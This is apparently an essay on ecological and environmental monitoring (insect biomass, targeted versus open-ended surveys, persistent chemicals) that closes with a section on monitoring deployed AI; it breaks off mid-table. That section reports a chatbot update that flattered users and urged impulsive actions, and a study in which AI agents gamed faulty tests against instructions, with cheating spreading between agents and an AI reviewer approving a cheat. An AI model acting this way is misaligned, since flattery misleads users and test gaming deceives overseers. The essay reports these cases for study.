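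Weight is also an incomplete measure, since one large beetle can outweigh hundreds of midges. According to *Are Findings of Key Insect Metrics Generalizable Across Different Taxa in Malaise Trap Samples?* (2025), total weight generally rises and falls with the number of insects, but may not where large species are common. Evidence is mixed on whether weight also tracks the number of species. A Bavarian survey in 2019 found that insects from intensively farmed fields weighed about as much as those from meadows and forests but belonged to far fewer species. *Effects of land cover and protected areas on flying insect diversity*, which used DNA to identify insects from 75 German traps, found that lower weight generally went with fewer species.

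Because the society kept its catches, researchers can also check the numbers of insects and species at the Krefeld sites. Sorg, Ssymank and Hörren (2019), in *Bestandsrückgänge von Insekten in Schutzgebieten*, report from unpublished work that in most cases examined, both had fallen sharply along with the weight.

The record is least informative about other places. Of the 63 sites, 57 were in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Hallmann and colleagues cite a British study that ran suction traps at four sites from 1973 to 2002 and found a decline at only one. Those traps stood 12 metres high and caught mostly one family of flies, whereas Malaise traps catch insects within about a metre of the ground.

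Larger datasets have given different results. A synthesis of American records by Crossley and colleagues found no overall increase or decline in insects and related animals. A 2020 synthesis by van Klink and colleagues found declines in land insects but increases in freshwater ones. The American average is a good reason not to apply the 76% figure to the whole world, but it does not refute a German decline, since gains in some places can cancel losses in others. The Krefeld catches are strong evidence of a large insect decline in lowland reserves in western Germany, though they cannot establish its size to within a few per cent.

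### Full bottles in 2022

In summer 2022 Julia Rothacher, a doctoral student, found that many of her one-litre trap bottles were full in less than two weeks. She said in Anliegen Natur's *Interview zur Nature-Veröffentlichung von Müller et al. (2023)* (2024) that some catches weighed more than twice as much as those from similar periods in earlier years. Her colleagues wondered whether favourable weather had caused the large catches, and whether bad weather could explain the earlier decline.

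*Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (Müller, Hothorn and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the Krefeld data. Hallmann's team had looked mostly at the weather while the traps were running. Müller's team added unusual weather at earlier stages of the insects' lives. A warm, dry winter might harm overwintering insects, for example, and a poor spring might affect hatching. With these variables included in the model, no clear yearly trend remained. The model also predicted well the weights of other catches from 2016 to 2022, which the team had not used to build it.

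In a German summary, *Witterung und Witterungsanomalien erklären den Rückgang und Anstieg der Insektenbiomasse in Deutschland* (2024), the team confirmed that the decline was real. They thought climate change had very probably made bad combinations of weather more common, but acknowledged that the record was too short to establish this.

Predicting new catches is a harder test than fitting old ones, but critics doubt that these catches were comparable. Hallmann, de Kroon and colleagues published a rebuttal in *Nature* in March 2025. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weather not the sole cause of ongoing insect decline*, they objected that some of the new samples came from artificially created spaces in forests, where insects are naturally more plentiful. The new catches came partly from studies of tree deaths and forest management, while the Krefeld traps stood in open country.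 Müller's team adjusted for the type of trap, but not in a way that would remove a difference between habitats, so that difference could explain some of the apparent recovery.

Mühlethaler and colleagues add that the test relied mainly on variation in weather within each year. A model can correctly predict that catches will be heavier in a warm fortnight than in a cold one without explaining why catches were lighter in 2016 than in 1989. However, their own traps ran in 2020 and 2021, so they could not have recorded the heavy catches of 2022.

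Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature* quotes de Kroon as accepting that climate change affects insects. He complained that Müller's paper drew attention away from habitat loss, pesticides and excess fertiliser. Müller's team replied to the rebuttal in the same volume of *Nature*. In *Complex unsuitable weather conditions as a key stressor for insect populations in the temperate zone*, Müller (2026) maintains that weather mainly drives the total weight of insects, while land use shapes which species live where. The survey of 75 traps found that land cover explained differences in weight between sites better than weather did. That does not settle the dispute, because land cover varies mostly from place to place, and Müller's claim is about changes from year to year.

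### One decline, three explanations

Grevé, Marx and colleagues (2024), in *Insect Decline—Evaluation of Potential Drivers of a Complex Phenomenon*, compared mostly the same catches with 92 possible causes. They found the strongest links with the spread of towns and with changes in land management, such as more intensive use of grassland and more crops for animal feed and bioenergy. They found no obvious link with weather or pesticides.

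All seven authors work for Bayer, which makes pesticides. Their pesticide data also have gaps, because the spraying surveys began in 1996, seven years after the first catches, and the team had to estimate the use of treated seed. The other results need caution too, because the team compared statewide figures year by year, and with 92 candidates and fewer than 30 years, some would match the decline by chance.

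Hallmann's team found that weather explained little of the decline, Müller's team found that it explained most of it, and Grevé's team found that land management was a more likely cause. They could disagree because many other things also changed over the decades in which the catch fell. As with the vultures, separating the causes would take comparisons or experiments that the counts do not contain.

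Some farmers unintentionally created something close to an experiment by planting strips of wild flowers near the traps after the first year of Mühlethaler's study. They may have done so because of the project. At two sites, the heaviest catches moved from the reserve to the former cropland. This shows that land use can quickly change where insects gather, but not whether it changes how many there are.

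The missing pesticide records are harder to replace. Sorg, Ssymank and Hörren report that farmers did not have to tell conservation authorities what they sprayed, even inside reserves. Scientists can still count the species in the society's bottles, but they cannot use them to work out what farmers applied to each neighbouring field in 1989.

### Fixed sites and shared methods

Dauber (2024), in a comment also called *Where have all the insects gone?*, writes that the Krefeld work opened a "political window" in Germany, although scientists had been reporting losses of farmland wildlife for decades. Federal and state governments began to fund new monitoring, and the federal research ministry paid for Mühlethaler's study. Dauber directs the biodiversity institute at the Thünen Institute, a federal research body that helped design MonVIA, a farmland monitoring programme meant to identify causes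 as well as trends. MonVIA includes methods for volunteers to monitor wild bees.

A separate network uses Malaise traps. In its *Technischer Leitfaden* (technical guide), the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research (UFZ) asks participants to choose fixed sites, preferably near a climate station, and sample them continuously for more than ten years. They send their catches to one laboratory, which weighs them and counts the insects. This design avoids the main weaknesses of the Krefeld record, in which the sites kept changing and Hallmann's team had to estimate the weather afterwards. Müller's team has also called for national monitoring of insect biomass, so the two sides of the weather dispute agree that better data are needed.

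Sorg, Ssymank and Hörren recommend keeping all samples and identifying species from their DNA. They also want monitoring programmes to routinely record land use and local pesticide contamination. Without those records, a national network could show how far the decline extends, but researchers would still struggle to explain it.

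## Whether monitoring should start from a question

The scientists who want new insect programmes to record pesticides and land use already suspect both of causing the decline. Their plans are therefore partly targeted, even though the traps catch any insect that flies in. Ecologists have long disagreed about whether monitoring should start from such suspicions, or whether it is also worth measuring many things in case the data reveal something unexpected.

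### Counting ducks to choose between theories

In *Monitoring for conservation*, Nichols and Williams (2006) argue against open-ended monitoring. Their example of good practice is how North American governments set hunting limits for mallards.

Managers did not know whether hunting lowered the ducks' survival or mostly killed birds that would have died anyway. They also did not know how strongly crowding held back breeding. Two possible answers to each question gave four models of the population, and in 1995 the managers gave each model a weight of 0.25. Every spring they compared the models' predictions with an aerial survey of about 3.6 million square kilometres and moved weight towards the models that had predicted well. If $w_i$ is a model's weight and $L_i$ is the probability it gave to the count that surveyors obtained, the standard rule for the new weight is

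$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

Every count helps set the next season's hunting rules, because it is used to update the models' weights. If a count were twice as likely under one model as under each of the other three, that model's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, and it would have more influence on the rules.

In open-ended surveys, as Nichols and Williams describe them, biologists usually count animals until a statistical test shows a decline, then either act or begin a study of the cause. Some premises of the argument against this approach are stronger than others.

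One argument for starting from a question is that inference is otherwise weak, because many explanations fit a record that nobody designed to tell them apart. The Krefeld insect catches support this argument, since three teams explained them in three different ways.

Another objection is that detecting a decline takes too long. People who rely on a significance test presume that nothing has changed until the evidence is strong, and the population may keep shrinking in the meantime. But targeted counts of the same animals would be just as noisy, so they would not shorten the wait. Managers can respond sooner by choosing the best action on present evidence, as the mallard managers do, without waiting for a significant result. This requires a list of possible actions, which managers lack when the threat is a surprise.

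Nichols and Williams also complain that an open-ended survey doesn't set out in advance what to do if the numbers fall. A second study then has to follow, and the two together can cost more than one well-designed programme. They add that finding a remedy matters more to managers than knowing the cause. That would have been poor advice in the case of the vultures, because nobody would have thought of banning a cattle painkiller without first finding out what was killing the birds.

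They argue that no programme can be sure of catching surprises and that targeted programmes catch some anyway. The mallard survey, for instance, also revealed an unexpected decline in pintail ducks in the late 1970s and 1980s. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the choice between two kinds of programme depends on how often each one catches surprises.

Their final premise, that money is short and many known problems still need attention, is hard to dispute. According to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian research programme, researchers found that 1,176 of the 1,938 species listed under Australia's main conservation law had not been monitored at all.

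Nichols and Williams concede that open-ended surveys revealed the decline of Britain's farmland birds, and that such surveys may be justified in regions so little studied that nobody can form a hypothesis. They do not want to abolish existing programmes.

### Questions that change

Lindenmayer and Likens (2010), in *The science and application of ecological monitoring*, also want monitoring to start from a question, but they expect the question to change. They recommend starting with a conceptual model, a diagram of how the parts of an ecosystem affect one another, because it produces predictions that the data can contradict.

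In adaptive monitoring, researchers set a question, design the study, collect and analyse the data, then use the results to revise the question or the methods. If a team that samples a stream every month learns that most of the nitrate leaves during storms, it can add storm samples while keeping the monthly ones, so the old series continues. At Hubbard Brook, chemists run a new analytical method alongside the old one, sometimes for more than a year, before they switch. Some new questions still need a separate study because the existing data cannot answer them.

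Lindenmayer and Likens argue that unfocused monitoring fails, citing a review of more than 55 programmes on New Zealand's tussock grasslands, nearly half of which never reported their results. They also criticise "laundry lists", where a programme measures so many things that it does most of them badly. The New Zealand figure is good evidence of waste, but it doesn't show that the lack of a question caused it. Programmes also go unreported because staff leave or money runs out, and the review gives no comparable figure for programmes that did start from a question.

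Adaptive monitoring helps researchers respond to a surprise once it is in their data, but it helps them less in deciding what to measure so that one can appear. Lindenmayer and colleagues warn that researchers who never question their preconceptions may find only what they are looking for.

### How broad a question can be

Lindenmayer and Likens had named two programmes that, in their view, collected data first and thought of questions later: the Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute in Canada and PPBio, which has sites in Brazil and Australia. Scientists from both replied in a letter, *Planning forwards* (Haughland, Hero and colleagues, 2010). They wrote that their programmes did have a question: how does biodiversity change as human activities change? The question had to be broad because several pressures act at once over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and no study of a single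 forest can capture their combined effect.

In their response to the letter from Haughland and colleagues, Lindenmayer and Likens objected that the Alberta programme spaced its sites evenly, without regard to logging, fire or vegetation. Neither programme included experimental treatments. Such a survey can show whether conditions are improving or deteriorating, but makes it hard to separate the causes. For example, if every logged plot also has a road, and these plots have lost 30% of their birds, the data cannot show how much of the loss is due to logging. A researcher who set out to measure the effect of logging would look for logged plots without roads.

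Part of the disagreement between the two sides is about what counts as a question. Asking how biodiversity responds to human activity helps researchers choose sites and species, but it makes no prediction that a result could contradict. Such a question can guide a search for change but is not much use for explaining the change.

In *Effective ecosystem monitoring requires a multi‐scaled approach*, Sparrow, Edwards and colleagues (2020) suggest monitoring whole landscapes to show where and when change occurs, using open-ended field surveys to show what is changing and by how much, and using targeted studies to look for causes. They also argue that data from targeted studies are hard to reuse. Exceptions include the ozone readings from Halley and the stored stream water from Hubbard Brook, which scientists could reuse because people had kept to consistent methods and looked after the results.

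### A formula for dividing the budget

The most careful attempt to settle the dispute is a model by Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*. An agency has a budget $B$. It spends $v$ on targeted monitoring and the rest, $B-v$, on open-ended monitoring, and it wants two things from the money. It hopes to manage a known problem better, which would bring a benefit $R$. It also hopes to avoid a loss $C$ from a threat that nobody has foreseen, which arises with probability $f$. The expected net benefit is

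$$V(v) = R\,[1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)] - fC\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that the targeted and open-ended programmes, respectively, solve the known problem, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their probabilities of detecting an unforeseen threat, if there is one. All four depend on how much the agency spends on each programme. The first part of the formula is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one programme succeeds. The second part is the expected loss if both programmes miss the threat.

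Suppose the agency has to put all its money into one programme. Targeted monitoring is then worth $Rq_1 - fC(1-p_1)$ and open-ended monitoring $Rq_2 - fC(1-p_2)$. Open-ended monitoring is the better choice when

$$p_2 - p_1 > \frac{R}{fC}\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

Open-ended monitoring's advantage at catching surprises has to outweigh its disadvantage at solving the known problem, with each weighted by how much is at stake. If the expected loss $fC$ is twice the benefit $R$, and targeted monitoring is 60 percentage points better at solving the known problem, open-ended monitoring has to be at least 30 points better at catching surprises.

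### Two hundred insect colonies

Wintle and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented insect species that has about 200 colonies. Good management would add 10 colonies, so $R = 10$. An unforeseen disaster would destroy 100 colonies and has a 1% chance of happening, so $fC = 1$. Given the whole $100,000 budget, targeted monitoring has an 80% chance of solving the known problem and open-ended monitoring has about a 30% chance.

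Targeted monitoring alone yields 7.0 extra colonies on average, compared with 2.05 for open-ended monitoring alone. But the best plan is to spend about 57% of the budget on targeted monitoring and the rest on open-ended monitoring, because spending more than about $60,000 on targeted monitoring adds little. If the total budget is below about $70,000, the agency does best by spending it all on targeted monitoring.

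Nearly all the gain comes from open-ended monitoring giving the agency a second chance to solve the known problem, rather than from catching surprises. The figure of 2.05 implies that open-ended monitoring catches only 5% of disasters ($10 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.95 = 2.05$). Since the expected loss is one colony, catching surprises is worth at most 0.05 of a colony. The second chance can raise the probability of solving the known problem from 0.80 to $1 - (0.2 \times 0.7) = 0.86$, which is worth up to 0.6 of a colony, or 12 times as much. This larger gain depends on the two programmes failing independently of each other.

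Surprises alone would justify putting the whole budget into open-ended monitoring only if $fC$ exceeded $10 \times 0.5 / 0.05 = 100$ colonies. Even if the disaster were certain, the agency would just break even.

Open-ended monitoring would be the better choice with other numbers, especially where an undetected threat could do enormous damage. Wintle and colleagues conclude that funding it can be rational, but only if it is both more likely than targeted monitoring to discover or confirm something new and important, and the expected benefit of doing so is much larger than the benefit of better management. They consider these conditions hard to meet, and they could not find a programme that set out this reasoning before it began.

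### Numbers nobody has

Some of the quantities an agency would need for the model are very hard to estimate. Wintle and colleagues think past records could give the frequency of unforeseen threats, $f$, to within a factor of ten. An error that large can reverse the answer. If an agency thinks open-ended monitoring needs an advantage of 10 percentage points, the true requirement could be anywhere from 1 point to 100.

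Surprises are common in ecology. *Understanding and Predicting Ecological Dynamics* reports that most of the well-established field ecologists in a survey had encountered at least one in their careers. But many ecological surprises threaten no one, so the survey can't be used to estimate $f$.

The probabilities of detection, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are even harder to estimate, because no one can calculate statistical power for a hypothesis that does not exist yet. The model also assumes that detecting a threat prevents the whole loss, but PCBs, TBT and PFOS all did damage for years after they were detected. If people act in time on only 40% of detections, the value of detecting surprises falls by 60%.

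### Records that confirm a suspicion

In most of the real examples that Wintle and colleagues give in favour of open-ended monitoring, someone other than the people doing the monitoring noticed the problem first. One example is devil facial tumour disease, a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils. Wildlife officials had counted animals by spotlight from Tasmania's roads since 1975, partly to monitor threatened species and partly to regulate hunting. When the disease appeared, researchers used these counts to link its emergence to a fall in the number of devils. A new study would have been slow and difficult because the disease spread so fast that few healthy populations remained for comparison.

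Reports from property owners revealed white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of bats, in the eastern United States. An existing programme tracked bats legally listed as threatened and incidentally counted other species. Its records showed how fast and how far the bats were declining. Similarly, the North American Breeding Bird Survey confirmed steep declines in grassland birds that people had already noticed.

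In these cases the old records supplied a baseline that nobody could have measured later, as the Indian road counts did for vultures. This is a real benefit, but it is different from discovering a hazard, and it depends on someone else noticing the hazard first. People are likely to notice tumours on devils' faces, but much less likely to notice a chemical building up in their blood. It is uncertain how much time the records saved. For both the devils and the bats, Wintle and colleagues rely partly on personal communications from people who worked on the disease.

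### What information is worth to a decision

Economists define the value of information as the improvement that a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing. Bennett, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *When to monitor and when to act*, apply the idea to conservation. If $P(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$, and $V(a,s)$ is the result of taking action $a$ in that state, then perfect information is worth

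$$\sum_s P(s)\max_a V(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,V(a,s)$$

The first part is the average result if the manager always learns the true state before acting. The second is the result of the best single choice without that knowledge.

Suppose a park can afford to control either grazing or fire. There is a 60% chance that grazing is causing an animal's decline and a 40% chance that fire is. Controlling the actual cause would save ten populations, and controlling the other would save none. Without more information, the manager controls grazing and expects to save six. With perfect information the manager would save all ten, so the information is worth four populations. A survey that confirms the decline but leaves the odds at 60 to 40 is worth nothing, because the manager would make the same choice.

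Bal, Tulloch and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the value of monitoring species in multi‐species, multi‐threat systems*, used this approach to compare open-ended with targeted monitoring, and found that open-ended monitoring generally brought far lower benefits. Bal and Rhodes (2018), in *The Manager's Dilemma*, describe one of the study's two cases, which covered three mammals (the greater bilby, the northern quoll and the pale field-rat) in the Pilbara, a dry region of Western Australia. The mammals faced two threats, overgrazing and more frequent fires. The budget could not cover both threats, and managers could monitor at most two species. The best plan was to control grazing as an experiment and monitor the bilby, while open-ended monitoring had no benefit.

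That result is useful to a manager who must choose between two suspected causes, but it is much less informative about unforeseen hazards. In the study, "targeted" monitoring meant managing a threat and observing the effect, while "surveillance" meant observing without an experiment. The study therefore largely compared experiment with observation, and experiments are better at separating causes.

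The list of threats was also complete from the start. Suppose the bilbies were really dying of a new disease. The disease is not on the list, so its probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, the probability of the disease after a monitoring result $y$ is

$$P(\text{disease}\mid y) = \frac{P(y\mid \text{disease})\times 0}{P(y)} = 0$$

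The method therefore assigns no value to discovering the disease, however good the monitoring is. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the method cannot account for the value of finding unknown threats.

### The discoveries people remember

Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, list 15 reasons to monitor, including catching poachers, training volunteers and persuading donors. Another is "taking the pulse of nature", or keeping watch without a specific aim. They accept that this has occasionally led to important discoveries and cite the ozone hole, though the measurements at Halley were narrower than "taking the pulse of nature" suggests. But they observe that "we only remember the wins", and expect that the vast majority of data collected this way will never be used.

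A serious objection to arguing from famous cases is that they don't show how many programmes found nothing. Suppose open-ended programmes have made five great discoveries. If there have been 50 programmes, one in ten succeeded, which might be an excellent return, but if there have been 5,000, the rate is one in a thousand. Accounts of the five discoveries would be the same in both cases.

The objection does not show that open-ended monitoring is a bad investment, because no one has counted the failures, and Helmstedt and colleagues give no figure for unused data. Hazards that no programme detected are also missing from the record, and broader monitoring might have caught some of them. Supporters of targeted monitoring also choose successes as their examples, such as the pintail ducks and the acid rain at Hubbard Brook. No one has counted the targeted programmes that missed surprises they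 could have detected.

A fair test would follow every programme for decades from its first grant and count what it finds and misses. Wintle and colleagues suggest starting with human disease, where the records are better. Researchers could count the new outbreaks over 20 years, measure how long each went undetected, and compare that with spending on general and targeted surveillance. This would give rough estimates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ in one field, though they might not apply to chemicals or insects.

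### Routine counts with bursts of extra sampling

In *Putting the ‘Adaptive’ in Adaptive Monitoring*, Pollock, Braga and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the choice by keeping a routine programme running with fixed methods and adding short bursts of intensive sampling when something unusual happens. The trigger could be a simple oddity, such as three bird calls that the software cannot recognise, or a departure from what a statistical model predicts. A camera that photographs an invasive predator could switch on other cameras nearby. Experts could check the alerts and adjust the thresholds.

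This approach uses a cheap alarm to prompt a closer look, and it works better for sudden events than for slow ones. A decline of 3% a year may never produce a reading unusual enough to trigger an alert, so routine counts are still needed to detect it. The alarm is also limited to what the sensors can measure, so a system that relies on microphones cannot detect a new chemical in the water.

The extra data can also distort the long record. Suppose 52 weekly readings of nitrate in a stream average 2 milligrams per litre, and a storm triggers 48 more readings that average 10. A simple average of all 100 readings is 5.84, nearly three times the weekly figure, although the stream was normal for most of the year. Pollock and colleagues recognise this problem and call for better statistical methods to combine the two kinds of data. Their case studies are hypothetical, so it is not yet known how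 well the system would work or how many false alerts it would raise.

### Restricting chemicals that last

Monitoring also competes for money with measures that don't depend on discovering a hazard first. The European Environment Agency's editors suggested treating persistence as a warning in itself, and the European Union's chemicals law partly does so. Regulators can list a substance as of very high concern because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, even without evidence that it is toxic. One way to qualify as very persistent is to have a half-life of more than 60 days in water.

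Persistence matters because it limits what a warning can achieve. If a pollutant has reached concentration $N$ when emissions stop, and its molecules survive for $\tau$ years on average, the total exposure still to come is

$$\int_0^\infty N e^{-t/\tau}\,dt = N\tau$$

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years, so the exposure remaining after emissions stop equals another 50 years at the level on the day they stopped. A restriction at the outset could have prevented this exposure, but monitoring could not, even if it detected the harm immediately.

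A rule based on persistence alone could have caught PCBs, CFCs and PFOS before anyone knew what harm they would do in the environment. If the rule had also required a chemical to build up in fat, it would have missed CFCs, which stay in the air, and PFOS, which binds to protein. Neither version would have caught diclofenac, which is short-lived, or 6PPD, which does its harm after turning into 6PPD-quinone. The rule also depends on suitable tests, and an unsuitable one misled German authorities about 3M's surfactants.

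Restrictions have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. CFCs replaced refrigerants that were more dangerous to the people using them, so an early ban would have exposed people to those dangers for longer unless industry had found another substitute. The selection problem also applies here, because people remember the persistent chemicals that turned out to be harmful. A fair assessment would also count the useful ones that never hurt anyone.

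In the model of Wintle and colleagues, a successful rule would lower $f$, the chance of an unforeseen disaster. If it prevented half of the disasters, open-ended monitoring would need twice the advantage at catching surprises to justify receiving the whole budget. But the rule would do nothing about wildlife diseases or short-lived drugs. An early warning is much more useful for a short-lived drug than for a long-lasting one, because exposure ends soon after people stop using it. Pakistan's vultures were declining by about half every year, so an effective ban on diclofenac one year earlier would have left roughly twice as many alive.

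## Monitoring the effects of deployed AI on society

A company can withdraw a faulty AI model within days. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. Early warning is therefore valuable, as it is with a short-lived drug. This is one reason for post-deployment monitoring, which means observing an AI system and its effects after its release to users.

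The AI policy essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS and credits Jonathan Zittrain with an earlier comparison to asbestos. It predicts that some AI harms will build up from many small exposures, in people who cannot be individually identified. Whether long-term records could detect such harms depends on several conditions, some of which hold better for monitoring rivers than for monitoring chatbots.

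### What tests before release leave out

Before releasing a model, a company decides which failures would matter, writes a test for each and compares the results with a standard. As in a risk assessment, any outcome missing from the list is left out of the evaluation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to the model GPT-4o got through such tests. Automated tests of its skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

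OpenAI finished releasing its GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

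The trial with users was a weak check because they judged the update by much the same standard used to train it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. The expert testers' impressions were a more independent check, just as the Dobson instrument at Halley was independent of the satellite.

The episode is poor evidence about unforeseen hazards, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. A test aimed at sycophancy might have caught it. The greater surprise was how people used the product. OpenAI writes that even a year earlier it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Tests before release can't show how people's habits will change afterwards.

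Staff noticed the change in the model after only two days of monitoring. The company gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice or came to harm, and conversation logs would not be enough to find out.

### Effects that no single conversation shows

An aggregate effect appears across many users or systems but not in any single conversation. Suppose that software for ranking job applicants selects 10% of one group for interview and 9% of another, equally qualified group. Each rejection would look ordinary, and a firm with 1,000 applicants from each group could not tell the gap from chance, because the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. An auditor who pooled the records of ten such firms could detect the bias, because with 10,000 applicants from each group the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

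Another aggregate effect arises when many firms use the same system. If ten firms each independently reject half their applicants, an applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use one model that scores the applicant the same way every time, the chance is 1 in 2, even though each firm still rejects half its applicants. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give shared CV-screening systems as an example of what monitoring could reveal.

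AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code that passed the faulty test.

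In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them then cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents kept silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

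The effect varied greatly between tasks and models. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use. They do show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how much the agents will cheat in a group. A company could still find each cheat by reading the agent's code, so monitoring agents after release might catch what earlier tests missed.

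### Summaries of millions of conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a system called Clio to study conversations without having people read millions of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, describes the steps. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, usually of what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and removes groups that contain few conversations or users. A language model then rates the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for private information.

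Clio is closer to open-ended monitoring than most tools for studying AI because it derives its groups from the data instead of a prepared list. *Clio* (2024) lists "monitoring for unknown unknowns" as one use. But Clio's descriptions of requests leave out what users did next. If someone asks about a medicine and then takes the wrong dose, Clio would probably record only a question about medicine.

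The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, relies on more targeted measures. For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, covering the skills involved, the complexity of the task, how independently Claude worked, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) also linked usage to a survey. People who delegated most to Claude expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year, yet they were the most optimistic about their work. This is evidence about the attitudes of Claude's users, who might no longer include people who had already lost their jobs.

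OpenAI published its categories for ChatGPT conversations in a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which sorts conversations into 24 topics and classifies users as asking, doing or expressing something. A separate study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied these categories to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It points out that the topic "Practical Guidance" combines questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice. If questions about symptoms doubled while those about religious practice fell by the same number, the topic's total would not change.

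The donated conversations give outsiders some independent evidence, but the study sorted them with OpenAI's models so that it could compare its results with the company's. The study acknowledges that the same company therefore makes both the product and the measuring tool. A bias common to OpenAI's models could affect both sets of results.

### Reports of harm

Other monitoring starts with harm. According to *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), the AI Incident Database collects failures from news reports and voluntary submissions. Counts from such sources are hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that they mix the amount of use, $E$, the rate of harm per use, $h$, and the share of harms that people report, $r$. In its simplest form, the number of reports is

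$$N = E \times h \times r$$

If reports triple while use quadruples and publicity doubles the share of harms that people report, the rate of harm per use changes by a factor of $3/(4 \times 2) = 0.375$, a fall of more than 60%. The total number of harms still rises by half, because use has quadrupled.

The framework therefore estimates trends in harm and exposure separately, using chatbots and self-harm as its worked example. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds a correction for late reports and tries to distinguish sudden spikes from a routine level of harm. It warns that analysts could reasonably disagree about where one phase ends and the next begins. Both methods borrow from epidemiology, but neither can detect a kind of harm that nobody reported.

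Stein and colleagues want governments to connect reports of harm with information about use. They distinguish three kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Who usually holds it | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Companies that host models | Amount of use in each industry | May reveal commercial opportunities |
| Application usage | Companies that build applications | Conversations shared with consent | Consenting users may not be typical |
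| Incidents and impacts | Usually outside observers | Reports of AI failures | An "incident" is hard to define |

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a risk-management profile from NIST, the American standards institute, both call for monitoring after release. Companies can choose whether to adopt either document.

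### Research papers and songs

Some effects of AI have appeared in records that people kept for other reasons. arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, has submission counts going back to 1991. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, about 15,600 fewer than it did.

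Boboris thinks AI tools are partly responsible. The totals alone don't distinguish papers written with AI from papers about AI. Avasthi (2026) notes in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years, which could reflect interest in the subject. But Boboris also reports that archives are receiving more papers per author each month, which is easier to explain by faster writing than by newcomers to a popular field.

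The counts also don't show whether the change is harmful. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support requests, a heavy load for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. From October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi objects that work done with AI is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. The limit also makes later counts harder to interpret, since they will reflect the rule as well as the technology.

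The music service Deezer has a series too, but it is only partly a reused record. Deezer would count uploads anyway, but it needed a purpose-built detector to identify AI-generated ones. The company's head of research told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had at first wondered whether the unfamiliar tracks were a new musical scene. Figures come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*:

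| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads |
|---|---:|---:|
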